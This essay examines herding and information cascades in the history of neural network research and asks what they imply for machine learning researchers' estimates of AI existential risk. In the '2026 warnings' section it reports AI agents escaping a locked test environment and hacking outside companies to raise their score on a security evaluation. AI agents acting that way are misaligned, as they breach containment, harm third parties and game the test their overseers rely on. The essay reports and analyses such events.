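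Economists call this an information cascade. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) presented one model of it, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently presented another. In the second paper's basic version, undecided people toss a coin instead of following their own evidence. Each choice then reveals less, and the chance of settling on the wrong answer rises to about 25%. If the first person to choose is known to be better informed than the rest, everyone else copies that person immediately, and the group uses only one piece of evidence.

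Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest tonsillectomy may be an example of herding. Surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children without controlled studies to support the practice, and around 1970 the operation was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. Bikhchandani and colleagues think scientific theories can spread the same way. Even physicists cannot check the evidence for every major theory, so a theory's acceptance probably depends partly on the reputation of its early supporters.

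Cascades are easy to break because they rest on little evidence. If a cascade began with two matching choices, one published result as reliable as a single private test is enough to make people consult their own tests again, even if thousands have copied since. Occasional public results also make the group more likely to end up right. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private tests were right 75% of the time, ten public results among 1,000 people raised the chance of being in the correct cascade from 81% to 98%.

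### Herding to protect a reputation

People may also follow the majority against their own evidence because dissent would make them look incompetent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their standing in the job market may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. Copying can be rational for the manager even though it is inefficient for society.

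Agreeing with a colleague can improve a researcher's reputation even when nobody knows who is right. Suppose that half of all researchers are good judges, who always reach the same verdict, and that the rest toss a coin. An employer compares a newcomer's verdict with a colleague's and assumes that both were honest. The chance that the newcomer is a good judge rises from 50% to 60% if they agree and falls to 33% if they disagree. This matters in research because it may take decades to find out whether a method works, while a hiring decision takes weeks.

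The example depends on good judges tending to agree with each other. Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required this, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in their comment *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that herding can arise without such agreement in almost all cases. Reputational herding is likely to be harder to break than a cascade. A slightly favourable result gives little protection to researchers worried about their reputation, so they may wait for a success that everyone can see.

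These models suggest four questions to ask about both periods:

- Did people give other researchers' choices or opinions as their reason?
- Did they ignore or hide evidence of their own that favoured neural networks?
- Did separate groups reach the verdict through their own experiments?
- Did the agreement break on slight new evidence, or only on strong evidence?

### The reasons people gave

Widrow and Nilsson, the best witnesses from the 1960s, said they stopped because they could not train more than one layer. People further from the experiments spoke more about the general mood. Peter Hart, who joined SRI when it was already changing direction, told Olazaran that the approach had "intellectually run out of esteem". Marshall Yovits, the funding official, recalled that investigators "just began to lose interest". Neither described a failed experiment of his own. This is roughly what a cascade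 would look like, with a few people acting on direct evidence and others acting on what those people did.

The evidence of deference is stronger for the 1970s, but mostly second-hand. Hinton remembered colleagues who believed that *Perceptrons* had shown neural networks to be nonsense. Papert later wrote that AI researchers were almost bound to "appropriate our work as a proof that neural nets were universally bad". By then neural networks were popular again, and he had an interest in blaming readers for that broad conclusion. In 1981 Minsky explained the lack of newcomers differently, saying that he and Papert had finished all the easy conjectures and left nothing for students to do. That might explain why few people proved further theorems about the simple perceptron, but students could still have worked on training multilayer networks.

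Herding may have helped draw researchers to neural networks in the first place. Jeremy Bernstein, the writer who interviewed Minsky in 1981, wrote that Rosenblatt was enormously persuasive and that many people followed his example and took up perceptrons. W. W. Bledsoe of the University of Texas said Rosenblatt was so convincing that "he just had to be right". If some researchers joined mainly on Rosenblatt's word, they may never have had good evidence in favour of networks, so their later departure does not show that they ignored it.

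In the 1990s and 2000s, reviewers gave technical reasons for dismissing neural networks, chiefly that training was not convex. Bengio's students feared that conferences would reject their papers, which is the motive in the model of reputational herding. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* tests a related model on stock analysts by comparing award winners with runners-up. The paper predicts that people with a high reputation will herd less, because they trust their own evidence more and can better survive a mistake. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio fit this prediction, since they had permanent posts and established names. But they had also worked on neural networks for many years, so they had more evidence and more to lose by leaving the field.

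Few people will tell an interviewer that they followed the crowd, so the scarcity of such admissions in either period is only weak evidence against herding.

### Evidence that people ignored or hid

There is no clear case from the 1960s of a researcher who had a good result with multilayer networks and dropped them anyway. Widrow had some success with a small one in 1962, but he published the result and kept trying for years. Nilsson comes closest, since he said that when his group gave up networks, he still expected them to be useful one day. But that was a hope rather than a result, and he was speaking in 1989, when it would have been embarrassing to say he had expected nothing.

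Some researchers in the 2000s hid the name of their method by leaving "neural networks" out of their titles, presumably because it would count against them. They still published their results, so the evidence was available to anyone who read past the title. Students who avoided the subject altogether did more harm to the field's shared evidence, because they never ran the experiments.

The record contains almost no other evidence on this question. Unpublished experiments would appear only in laboratory notebooks, rejected papers and old correspondence, and none of the histories discussed here uses such material systematically. Dozens of people may well have had encouraging results that they never published, or hardly anyone may have.

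### Separate experiments

Two of the three main American groups in the 1960s tried to train more than one layer and failed. This is good evidence that they did not simply copy each other, but their failures were weaker evidence against multilayer training than they seemed. If a method existed and a competent group looking in the right area would miss it half the time, two independent groups would both miss it only 25% of the time, so two failures would be a fair reason for doubt. But both groups used units with hard thresholds, for which backpropagation is useless, so they were almost certain to fail whether or not a method existed for smoother units. They were misled by a shared assumption, which can affect independent researchers as much as copying can.

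Rosenblatt's group had much the same evidence and carried on, as did several people in Europe and Japan. Olazaran found that Europe was relatively much stronger in neural network research in the 1970s than it had been earlier, while the symbolic approach dominated more completely in the United States. Bikhchandani and colleagues list such regional differences among the signs of a cascade. But funding is an equally good explanation, since ARPA mainly supported American laboratories. Much of the European work also belonged to neuroscience and psychology, where researchers were asking different questions and did not have to persuade the leaders of AI.

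By the 2000s, separate groups had tried neural networks on speech, handwriting and many other kinds of data, and most had found them about as good as the alternatives or somewhat worse. These results supported a modest preference for other methods but gave no reason to exclude neural networks.

Only a handful of laboratories knew how to train networks with many layers, so few researchers had direct evidence about them. The rest had to rely on reports of failure or extrapolate from smaller networks. The general opinion that deep networks would not work was therefore based on far fewer independent tests than there were people who held it.

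### What it took to change their minds

If the dismissal of the 1970s had been a pure cascade, a modest public result should have made AI researchers look again. Hopfield's 1982 paper added fairly little to earlier work on associative memory, and it brought large numbers of people into the field, but many of them were physicists who had taken no part in the original dismissal. The symbolic researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon mostly kept working on symbolic AI, even after backpropagation had become popular, so the revival happened largely because new people arrived.

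Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss a similar situation, in which two separate groups settle on different choices and someone who belongs to both later breaks one of the cascades. They suggest that society may benefit from keeping groups apart for a time and then combining what each has learned. As a respected physicist, Hopfield was well placed to break such a cascade.

Most computer vision researchers continued to reject neural networks through years of good results on digits, traffic signs and Chinese characters, and changed methods only after the large improvement in the 2012 ImageNet contest. A pure cascade, in which researchers followed one another rather than their own evidence, would have broken more easily. Either vision researchers had substantial evidence from their own tests, or dissent remained too risky until the result was too strong to ignore. Both would have led to a sudden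 change after ImageNet, so we can't tell from the timing which explanation is right.

In speech recognition, by contrast, a slight improvement on a small test in 2009 was enough for Microsoft to investigate further. Speech researchers' agreement was evidently weak enough for a slight result to disturb it, as one would expect in a cascade. But a laboratory that had weighed the evidence properly and was willing to check again would also have investigated, so Microsoft's response is only weak evidence of a cascade.

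### Evidence, money and machines

Researchers could have reached much of their agreement without copying one another. Everyone could see in 1965 that nobody had a reliable way to train a multilayer network, and in 2000 that SVMs matched ordinary networks on many problems with less trouble. But these facts explain why researchers chose other methods better than they explain why researchers believed networks had no future. The evidence for that belief was much weaker both times.

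Concentrated funding can also make one decision look like many. If Fleck was right that ARPA provided 75% of American AI funding in the decade from 1964, one agency could redirect most of the field. If funders judge correctly 70% of the time, a single funder will be wrong 30% of the time, while 21 funders who judge independently and follow the majority will be wrong about 3% of the time. Researchers who follow the money may have no opinion on whether the funder is right, so their moves are a poor guide to the evidence.

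Funders may copy one another too. In October 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $850 million computer programme that emphasised symbolic methods. The American and British governments quickly responded with their own programmes. According to Olazaran, this climate favoured AI research, and expert systems were the field's most important commercial product until then. The governments may have been reacting to the danger of falling behind Japan rather than to evidence about which methods worked. This is herding in the everyday sense but differs from a cascade, because one country's investment changed what the others stood to lose.

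Computer hardware is the other main explanation. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. One of her main examples was the long wait for deep neural networks. A serial computer is good at running a short program over and over on a few numbers at a time. To run a neural network, a computer has to fetch nearly all the network's weights for every answer, and it could do most of the calculations at once if its hardware allowed.

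The timing fits her argument quite well. The early neural network machines resembled analog computers, which were losing out to digital ones when the groups in California gave up. Olazaran notes that few people then thought simulating a parallel network was the best use of a serial computer. Forty years later, graphics processors suited neural networks far better and made the networks' advantages visible.

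Poor hardware explains the disappointing results, but not the conclusion people drew from them. Researchers in both periods knew that computers were improving quickly, so anyone who believed only that networks were too slow should have planned to try again later. Low opinions of networks may also have helped keep the hardware poor, since somebody might have built good chips for neural networks earlier if more laboratories had wanted them.

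### How much dissent a field needs

A field can put most of its effort into one method without any failure of judgement. Suppose a popular method has a 60% chance of being workable and an unpopular one has a 20% chance. If a method is workable, each researcher who tries it has an independent 5% chance of finding the solution. With 100 researchers to assign, the chance that at least one method succeeds is as follows.

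| On the popular method | On the unpopular method | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 59.6% |
| 95 | 5 | 61.4% |
| 90 | 10 | 62.7% |
| 67 | 33 | 64.9% |

The chance of success is highest when about two thirds of the researchers work on the popular method. The first ten to move to the unpopular method raise that chance by about three percentage points, and the next 23 raise it by only about two, because each additional person duplicates more of the others' work.

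In this example, the field does worse than it could if all 100 choose the popular method, even though everyone can agree that it is three times as likely to be workable. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made the general point in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community may need some people to pursue a theory that most members, perhaps including those pursuing it, consider less likely to be true. He argued that ambition can help, since a scientist who wants credit has a reason to leave a crowded line of research.

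Michael Strevens, another philosopher, examined this incentive in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In the example above, a newcomer who joins 99 others on the popular method has about a 0.6% chance of getting the credit, if all 100 are equally likely to get it. Working alone on the unpopular method would give a 1% chance. Some researchers should therefore choose the unpopular method out of self-interest, and the incentive weakens as more of them do.

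The prospect of later credit can keep some researchers working on an unpopular approach, but only if they can earn a living in the meantime. A doctoral student who expects conferences to reject neural network papers cannot count on still being in the field 15 years later to receive that credit. Reviewers who object to a whole approach therefore weaken this incentive.

Kevin Zollman studied a related problem in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). His simulated scientists repeatedly choose between two methods, try the one they currently think is better, and share the results with the colleagues they are connected to. When everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can lead the whole group to abandon the better method, and then nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups with fewer connections take longer to agree but are more often right. Scientists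 who start with stubborn opinions can also keep the group from giving up too early, but combining stubbornness with few connections may leave it divided for too long.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, later showed that the advantage of having fewer connections is not very robust. It appears mainly when learning is hard, because the group is small, each experiment provides little data, or the two methods are almost equally good. When learning is easier, having more connections does no such harm.

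Like the hard case, neural network research in the 1960s had only a few main groups. But the scientists in Zollman's model learn by repeating trials of existing methods, whereas the groups in California needed to invent a new one. More trials with hard thresholds would not have helped them. The model fits the later period better, when a few stubborn and partly isolated researchers kept producing evidence that the majority would not have gathered.

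By the calculations in the table, going from ten dissenters to none does more harm than going from 33 to ten. Almost nobody in the mainstream American AI laboratories of the 1970s was trying to train multilayer networks, while at least a few capable groups were doing so in the 2000s. Researchers therefore probably divided up the work worse in the 1970s, even though the leading ones had better reasons for leaving neural networks then.

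### The unfashionable ideas that failed

People tell the story of this dismissal because the researchers who kept working on neural networks eventually succeeded. Analog computers went out of favour at about the same time as Rosenblatt's perceptron, and hardly anyone accuses the engineers who dropped them of herding. If researchers dismiss 20 methods on similar evidence and one later succeeds, then giving each a 5% chance of success was about right. But a historian who looks only at the method that succeeded will think the researchers were badly wrong.

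To judge whether AI researchers dismissed ideas too readily, one would need to list everything they gave up on, regardless of what happened later, and count how many of those ideas succeeded. The histories of neural networks do not include such a count. Marvin Denicoff, who funded research at the Office of Naval Research, thought a research programme usually made 80 or 90% of its eventual progress within a few years. He had often heard people plead for "one more year" and another million dollars. Most of them presumably did not have an idea as important as backpropagation.

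Hindsight also affects the witnesses' accounts. Olazaran did his interviews in 1989, during a revival, and Cardon and colleagues did theirs after 2012. People who had left the field had reason to present their departure as a sensible response to technical difficulties, which makes the 1960s look less like herding than they may have been. Those who had stayed had reason to describe the opposition as blind conformity, which makes the 2000s look more like herding than they may have been.

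Some of the evidence was recorded before the outcome was known, and it deserves more weight than accounts given in hindsight. Simard and colleagues reported the problem with NIPS titles in 2003, nine years before the 2012 ImageNet result, and Block objected to the broad reading of *Perceptrons* within about a year of its publication.

### The cost in years

The turn away from neural networks in the 1960s may have delayed backpropagation by up to 15 years. This assumes that a well-funded group would otherwise have accepted something like Werbos's proposal in 1971, whereas the field took until 1986. It is an upper limit because the group might have failed to get the method working or lost interest after the first small experiments. The delay to useful products was probably shorter, since cheap computers and large datasets were also missing. Five years seems a reasonable guess, but there isn't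 enough historical evidence to determine the number.

Hardware roughly limits how long the turn away from neural networks in the 1990s could have delayed deep learning. Krizhevsky's 2012 network took five to six days to train on two graphics cards. If such cards doubled in speed every two years, the same training would have taken about three weeks in 2008, shortly after Nvidia made them easy to program for general use. Cards had less memory then, so researchers would have needed more of them or a smaller network. They would also have needed a collection like ImageNet, which might have appeared a year or two sooner. If enough people had believed in the approach, the same result could have come two to four years earlier.

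The total delay to modern deep learning is probably closer to the later estimate than to the sum of the two. Knowing about backpropagation in 1971 would have given researchers more time to solve the problem of shrinking gradients, but it would not by itself have produced the graphics cards of 2007. The total would be larger if greater interest in networks had led companies to develop suitable chips sooner, but there is no good way to estimate that effect.

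The people who left also did useful work elsewhere. SRI developed A*, and Widrow said in 1989 that even the cheapest modems contained a chip running his LMS algorithm. In the 1990s researchers improved SVMs and probabilistic methods that worked well on many practical problems. The net loss from the dismissal is the difference between this work and what the same people would have achieved with neural networks, and that difference could be quite small before fast hardware.

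### The 1960s

The experienced American groups were mostly not herding when they left neural networks. They had tried to train multilayer networks and failed, and they had attractive alternatives. Their failures were misleading evidence because they all used hard thresholds, but they were still responding to evidence. ARPA's preference for symbolic AI then made the move away from neural networks much larger than two technical failures alone would have.

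The neglect that followed in the 1970s looks more like herding. New researchers picked up the belief that neural networks did not work, often from people who had not tested it, and *Perceptrons* gave them a respectable reason not to look further. A cascade probably contributed, helped by the authority of Minsky and Papert. This conclusion is less certain, because most of the evidence is later recollection and almost none comes from students who considered neural networks and chose something else.

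### The 1990s

Researchers had good reasons of their own to prefer SVMs and other methods for much of their work, so the initial shift was again largely a response to evidence. Herding more plausibly explains why the preference became so hard to challenge. Students avoided neural networks for fear of rejection, authors avoided the term, and some reviewers objected to the whole approach regardless of its error rate. These are signs of reputational pressure, and some date from before anyone knew neural networks would win.

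The evidence does not show how many researchers privately thought better of neural networks than they admitted. If many did, reputational herding was a major cause of the dismissal, but if most sincerely believed that the methods were inferior, herding mainly affected students and people at the margins. The slow response to good results on digits and traffic signs fits either explanation, but the technical case for SVMs was strong, which makes it somewhat more likely that herding played the smaller role.

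## What does the episode suggest about machine learning researchers' views on AI risk?

Machine learning researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI may become, and no opinion about the risk dominates as the low opinion of neural networks once did. The best-known surveys come from a project led by Katja Grace that has questioned authors at the main AI conferences since 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth round, came out in September 2026 and reports answers from December 2024.

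### What the surveys found

The main risk question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. In 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer with round numbers, so if many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, relatively few people changing their answers can move the median from one to the other.

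Answers varied widely. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents in the latest round gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In the 2023 round, the middle 90% of answers to the main question ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

The wording of the risk question seems to have little effect on the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5% for most and 10% for one. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and the researchers who ran the 2023 survey wrote that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

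Only about 10% of the 19,874 people invited to the latest round replied. If people who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 34%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 26%. A modest bias could therefore turn the slight majority into a minority, though even a large bias would leave a substantial number of worried researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates in the 2023 round. This is reassuring, but the more worried people within each group may still have been more likely to reply.

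Self-selection can be much stronger when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard University event almost the same question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

Researchers look less worried when surveys ask about their main concerns. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose their top three concerns for the next few years, and even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. These results are compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about fake videos. In the latest AI Impacts round, 83% of respondents were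 substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

Researchers agree more about the need for safety research than about how fast AI should advance. In the latest survey round, 72% wanted more safety research. But 34% said faster development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one.

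### Why researchers disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience of machine learning, about two thirds of them academics. Their opinions formed two clusters. Some regarded AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstated those risks.

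The less worried respondents also knew less about AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement with them. Similarly, many people cited *Perceptrons* without knowing what it had proved.

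But the evidence for this explanation is thin. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Around a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks as part of their job, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation. Field also had respondents read a short article, usually about the dangers of AI or other technology, and it hardly changed their opinions. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the article should have had more effect, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

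People may also study AI safety because they are already worried. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares this to the philosophy of religion, where most specialists believe in God, but their belief is poor evidence of what philosophers in general think.

Self-selected specialists can still be right, however. In 2000 the people who knew most about deep networks were also enthusiasts who had chosen the subject, and their colleagues should have listened to them. But these enthusiasts could point to error rates on public datasets of handwritten digits, which any doubter could check. Safety researchers have far less checkable evidence about the risk of extinction.

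### Warnings in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into outside companies, including Hugging Face, to raise their score on a security evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach rattled even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had been a leading advocate of faster progress.

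A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (MLex, 2026) reports that they wanted Washington to back international work on technical and regulatory tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), so someone who thought catastrophe quite unlikely could reasonably sign. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on the 2012 ImageNet network.

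On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Several better-known researchers then gave their own estimates of the risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them, and IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports Hinton's.

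| Researcher | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI killing all humans within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, with no period given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Reportedly 70% | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

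Averaging these figures would make no sense, because they cover different periods and conditions. They are also not entirely independent. Hinton endorsed 10% in the same week that Hubinger gave almost the same figure for the same period, so he may have been agreeing with a number already in the news rather than giving one he had worked out himself. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

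People who are alarmed about AI may expect different futures. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October 2026 meeting where a working group tried to list the conditions under which AI systems could safely design their successors. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the resulting AI did not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer, an academic AI researcher, concluded that some participants imagined a more powerful version of today's software, while others imagined machines whose actions people could no longer understand.

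In the latest poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same poll in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. About 64% thought it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, yet nearly half expected AI's long-run effect to be good. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

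### Opposite lessons from the same history

The history of neural networks can support opposite arguments about AI risk. One is that experts confidently dismissed a technology that turned out to be powerful, so nobody should rely on them when they dismiss its dangers. The other is that AI researchers tend to follow one another, so their growing alarm since the summer of 2026 may also reflect conformity. LeCun accuses the field of following the crowd into large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which he does not expect to lead to human-level intelligence.

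The argument about dismissed dangers does not fit the surveys well, since about half of the respondents in December 2024 put the risk at 10% or more. It may fit earlier attitudes better. Conitzer remembers a 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California where futurists talked about an intelligence explosion and academics, including himself, disliked such speculation. He attributes their caution to the AI winters, when researchers had hurt the field's reputation by promising too much. For a long time, AI had worked less well than people hoped, but Conitzer notes that some approaches have more recently worked much better than expected. Caution that keeps researchers from overestimating progress can also lead them to underestimate it.

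The minority was right about neural networks, which makes all three arguments tempting, but trusting whoever the majority rejects leads to contradictory conclusions. It would mean trusting both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, and LeCun, who thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero.

### A different question, with slower feedback

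The dispute over neural networks was about which method would work, and researchers could test this by counting mistakes on the same images, as the ImageNet contest did. Predictions about human extinction from AI can't be tested this way. Surviving until 2036 would not refute someone who put the risk by then at 10%, and extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Researchers misjudged neural networks for years despite much better feedback, so their predictions about AI risk, whether alarming or reassuring, deserve less confidence than their technical judgements. The episode gives no reason to favour either kind of prediction.

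The two questions overlap because the danger depends partly on how capable AI becomes and how soon. AI Impacts asks researchers when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. Unbiased forecasters should move their dates later about as often as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction could be chance, especially since different people answered each time, but they fit a tendency to underestimate progress. The answers also depend heavily on wording. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the typical answer was 2098.

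Even people who had always believed in neural networks underestimated them. Bengio said in a TED talk, "We thought AI would happen in decades or centuries", but it might now take only a few years. That partly explains why he could work on neural networks for most of his career before treating their dangers as urgent.

But capable AI would cause a catastrophe only if it could do enormous damage in the physical world and either pursued goals that people did not intend or was misused. The history of neural networks has little bearing on whether these conditions would be met. In 1965, around the time two of the main American groups were abandoning neural networks, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. The passage, which Conitzer quotes, does not depend on how such a machine would work, so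 researchers could accept or reject Good's idea whatever they thought of neural networks.

### The holdouts disagree

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were all right to bet on neural networks, but they disagree about AI risk. Bengio has said the current path amounts to "playing Russian roulette with humanity". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Hinton's estimate of an eventual catastrophe at about 50% and LeCun's at 0%, while Field cites a post in which LeCun put it below 1%. Hinton also accepted a figure of 10% in 2026, but only for the next ten years.

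Their record on neural networks therefore doesn't show which of them to believe about risk. Siding with the two who agree would not help much either, since all three spent years discussing their ideas with each other, partly in a programme that Hinton directed. Temperament may also have contributed to their success. People who persist for decades while most of their colleagues disagree need to be unusually sure of themselves, and that confidence would also make them slow to abandon a mistaken opinion about risk.

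The three researchers' reasons are more informative than their record. If LeCun is right that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, some of the dangers that worry Hinton are further away, which leaves more time to prepare. This part of the disagreement is about what a method can do, which all three know a great deal about and experiments can test. Whether a much more capable system would turn against people is harder to test and further from their work on digits, speech and photographs.

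### The accusation of herding on language models

LeCun's complaint is closer to the earlier dispute than the arguments about extinction are, because it is also about which method will work. But many researchers seem to share his doubts. In Field's survey, only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. One respondent did not think it was "ever possible for neural techniques" to do so. In the October 2026 poll, 52.4% of researchers said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said current methods might be enough, and 19.4% said they were enough.

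Even if most AI work now concerns language models, most researchers do not believe these models will reach human level by themselves. Some presumably work on them for the funding, computers and jobs, as many researchers followed ARPA's money in the 1960s, and others because they produce the best results today. LeCun may be right that the field has concentrated too much of its effort on one approach. The number of people working on language models is a poor measure of how many expect them to succeed, so it is not strong evidence against him.

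Before 2012, reviewers rejected neural networks that were doing well on several tests, whereas LeCun doubts the long-term future of language models, which are already very successful. Language models have earned their popularity by the standard that won over vision researchers in 2012. Conitzer finds it very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI will be unable to do in the near future. Language models' success does not prove that they will reach human level, just as neural networks' modest results in 2000 did not prove that they had no future.

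### How much information a large survey contains

Suppose that many people estimate the same quantity, and that part of each person's error is shared with everyone else. They may all have read the same papers, for example. If σ² is the variance of one person's error and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the average of N answers has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

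With independent answers, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/N, so it keeps shrinking as more people answer. Otherwise only the individual errors cancel out, and the shared error remains. The number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000/100.9, or about ten.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 100 respondents | Worth of 1,000 respondents |
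|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

In the 2023 survey, 1,321 people answered the main risk question, with an average of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be about 7.3 points, and surveying ten times as many people would barely reduce it. Researchers can disagree widely and still share a large error, because a shared error moves every answer in the same direction without changing how far apart they are. For the same reason, the real correlation, which could be higher or lower than 0.1, can't be estimated from the survey answers.

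Language models offer an extreme example. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that about 240 models gave an average estimate of 10.2%, and that the standard deviation of their answers was only a fifth of the researchers'. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, some of which probably discuss the surveys of researchers, so their agreement is less impressive than it would be among 240 independent experts and may contain little more information than a few of those texts.

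### Discounting the experts

Someone who decides that a group of experts provides less evidence than its size suggests should move back towards the opinion they held before hearing from the group. Suppose a person initially sees a 20% chance that advanced AI poses a serious danger, and each independent expert who judges it "dangerous" or "safe" is right 70% of the time. If all the experts agree, the person's new estimate depends on how many of their verdicts count as independent.

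| Independent verdicts | Chance of danger if all say "safe" | Chance of danger if all say "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 4% | 58% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |

Discounting experts' views, however heavily, can move the person's estimate back toward 20% but never past it, whether the experts are reassuring or alarmed. Reassurance would be a reason to worry more only if experts were wrong about such questions more than half the time. Their mistake about neural networks is too little evidence of that, especially since people remember it because neural networks succeeded. Similarly, someone who suspects that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" influenced one another can count them as two or three independent opinions, but has no reason to treat their letter as evidence that AI is safe.

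Discounting the experts' opinion also makes a person rely more on their own starting guess. It hardly matters whether that guess was 20% or 40% if they then hear ten independent verdicts, but with none, they have only the guess. For an unprecedented risk, that guess may be worse than the experts' opinion, even if the experts copied each other to some extent.

### Who has evidence of their own

As with deep networks in 2000, most of the direct evidence about the most advanced AI systems is in a few places, in this case the companies that build them. The AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents these companies' researchers, because it recruited people through their publications and the companies have been publishing less. Warnings from inside the companies may therefore be based on information that academics do not have.

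But much of the evidence behind the warnings of 2026 was public. If a thousand people became more worried because of the attack on Hugging Face, they were all reacting to one incident, which should count as evidence only once. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, and then their fears entered the public mainstream within two months. This rapid change was not necessarily herding, since the incident was real and relevant. The survey answers from December 2024 came before the 2026 wave, so they cannot be a product of it.

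People who feel reassured about AI risk also rely on shared evidence. Everyone can see that AI has been in wide use for years without causing a global catastrophe, but this is a single observation, however many people find it reassuring. It is also weak evidence about systems more capable than those in use so far.

### What dissent costs

In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but phrase things publicly "to sound sensible". If so, public statements understate the alarm at their companies, much as authors once hid their interest in neural networks by leaving the term out of their titles. This is one former employee's account, but the motive is plausible because senior staff have careers and often a lot of money at stake.

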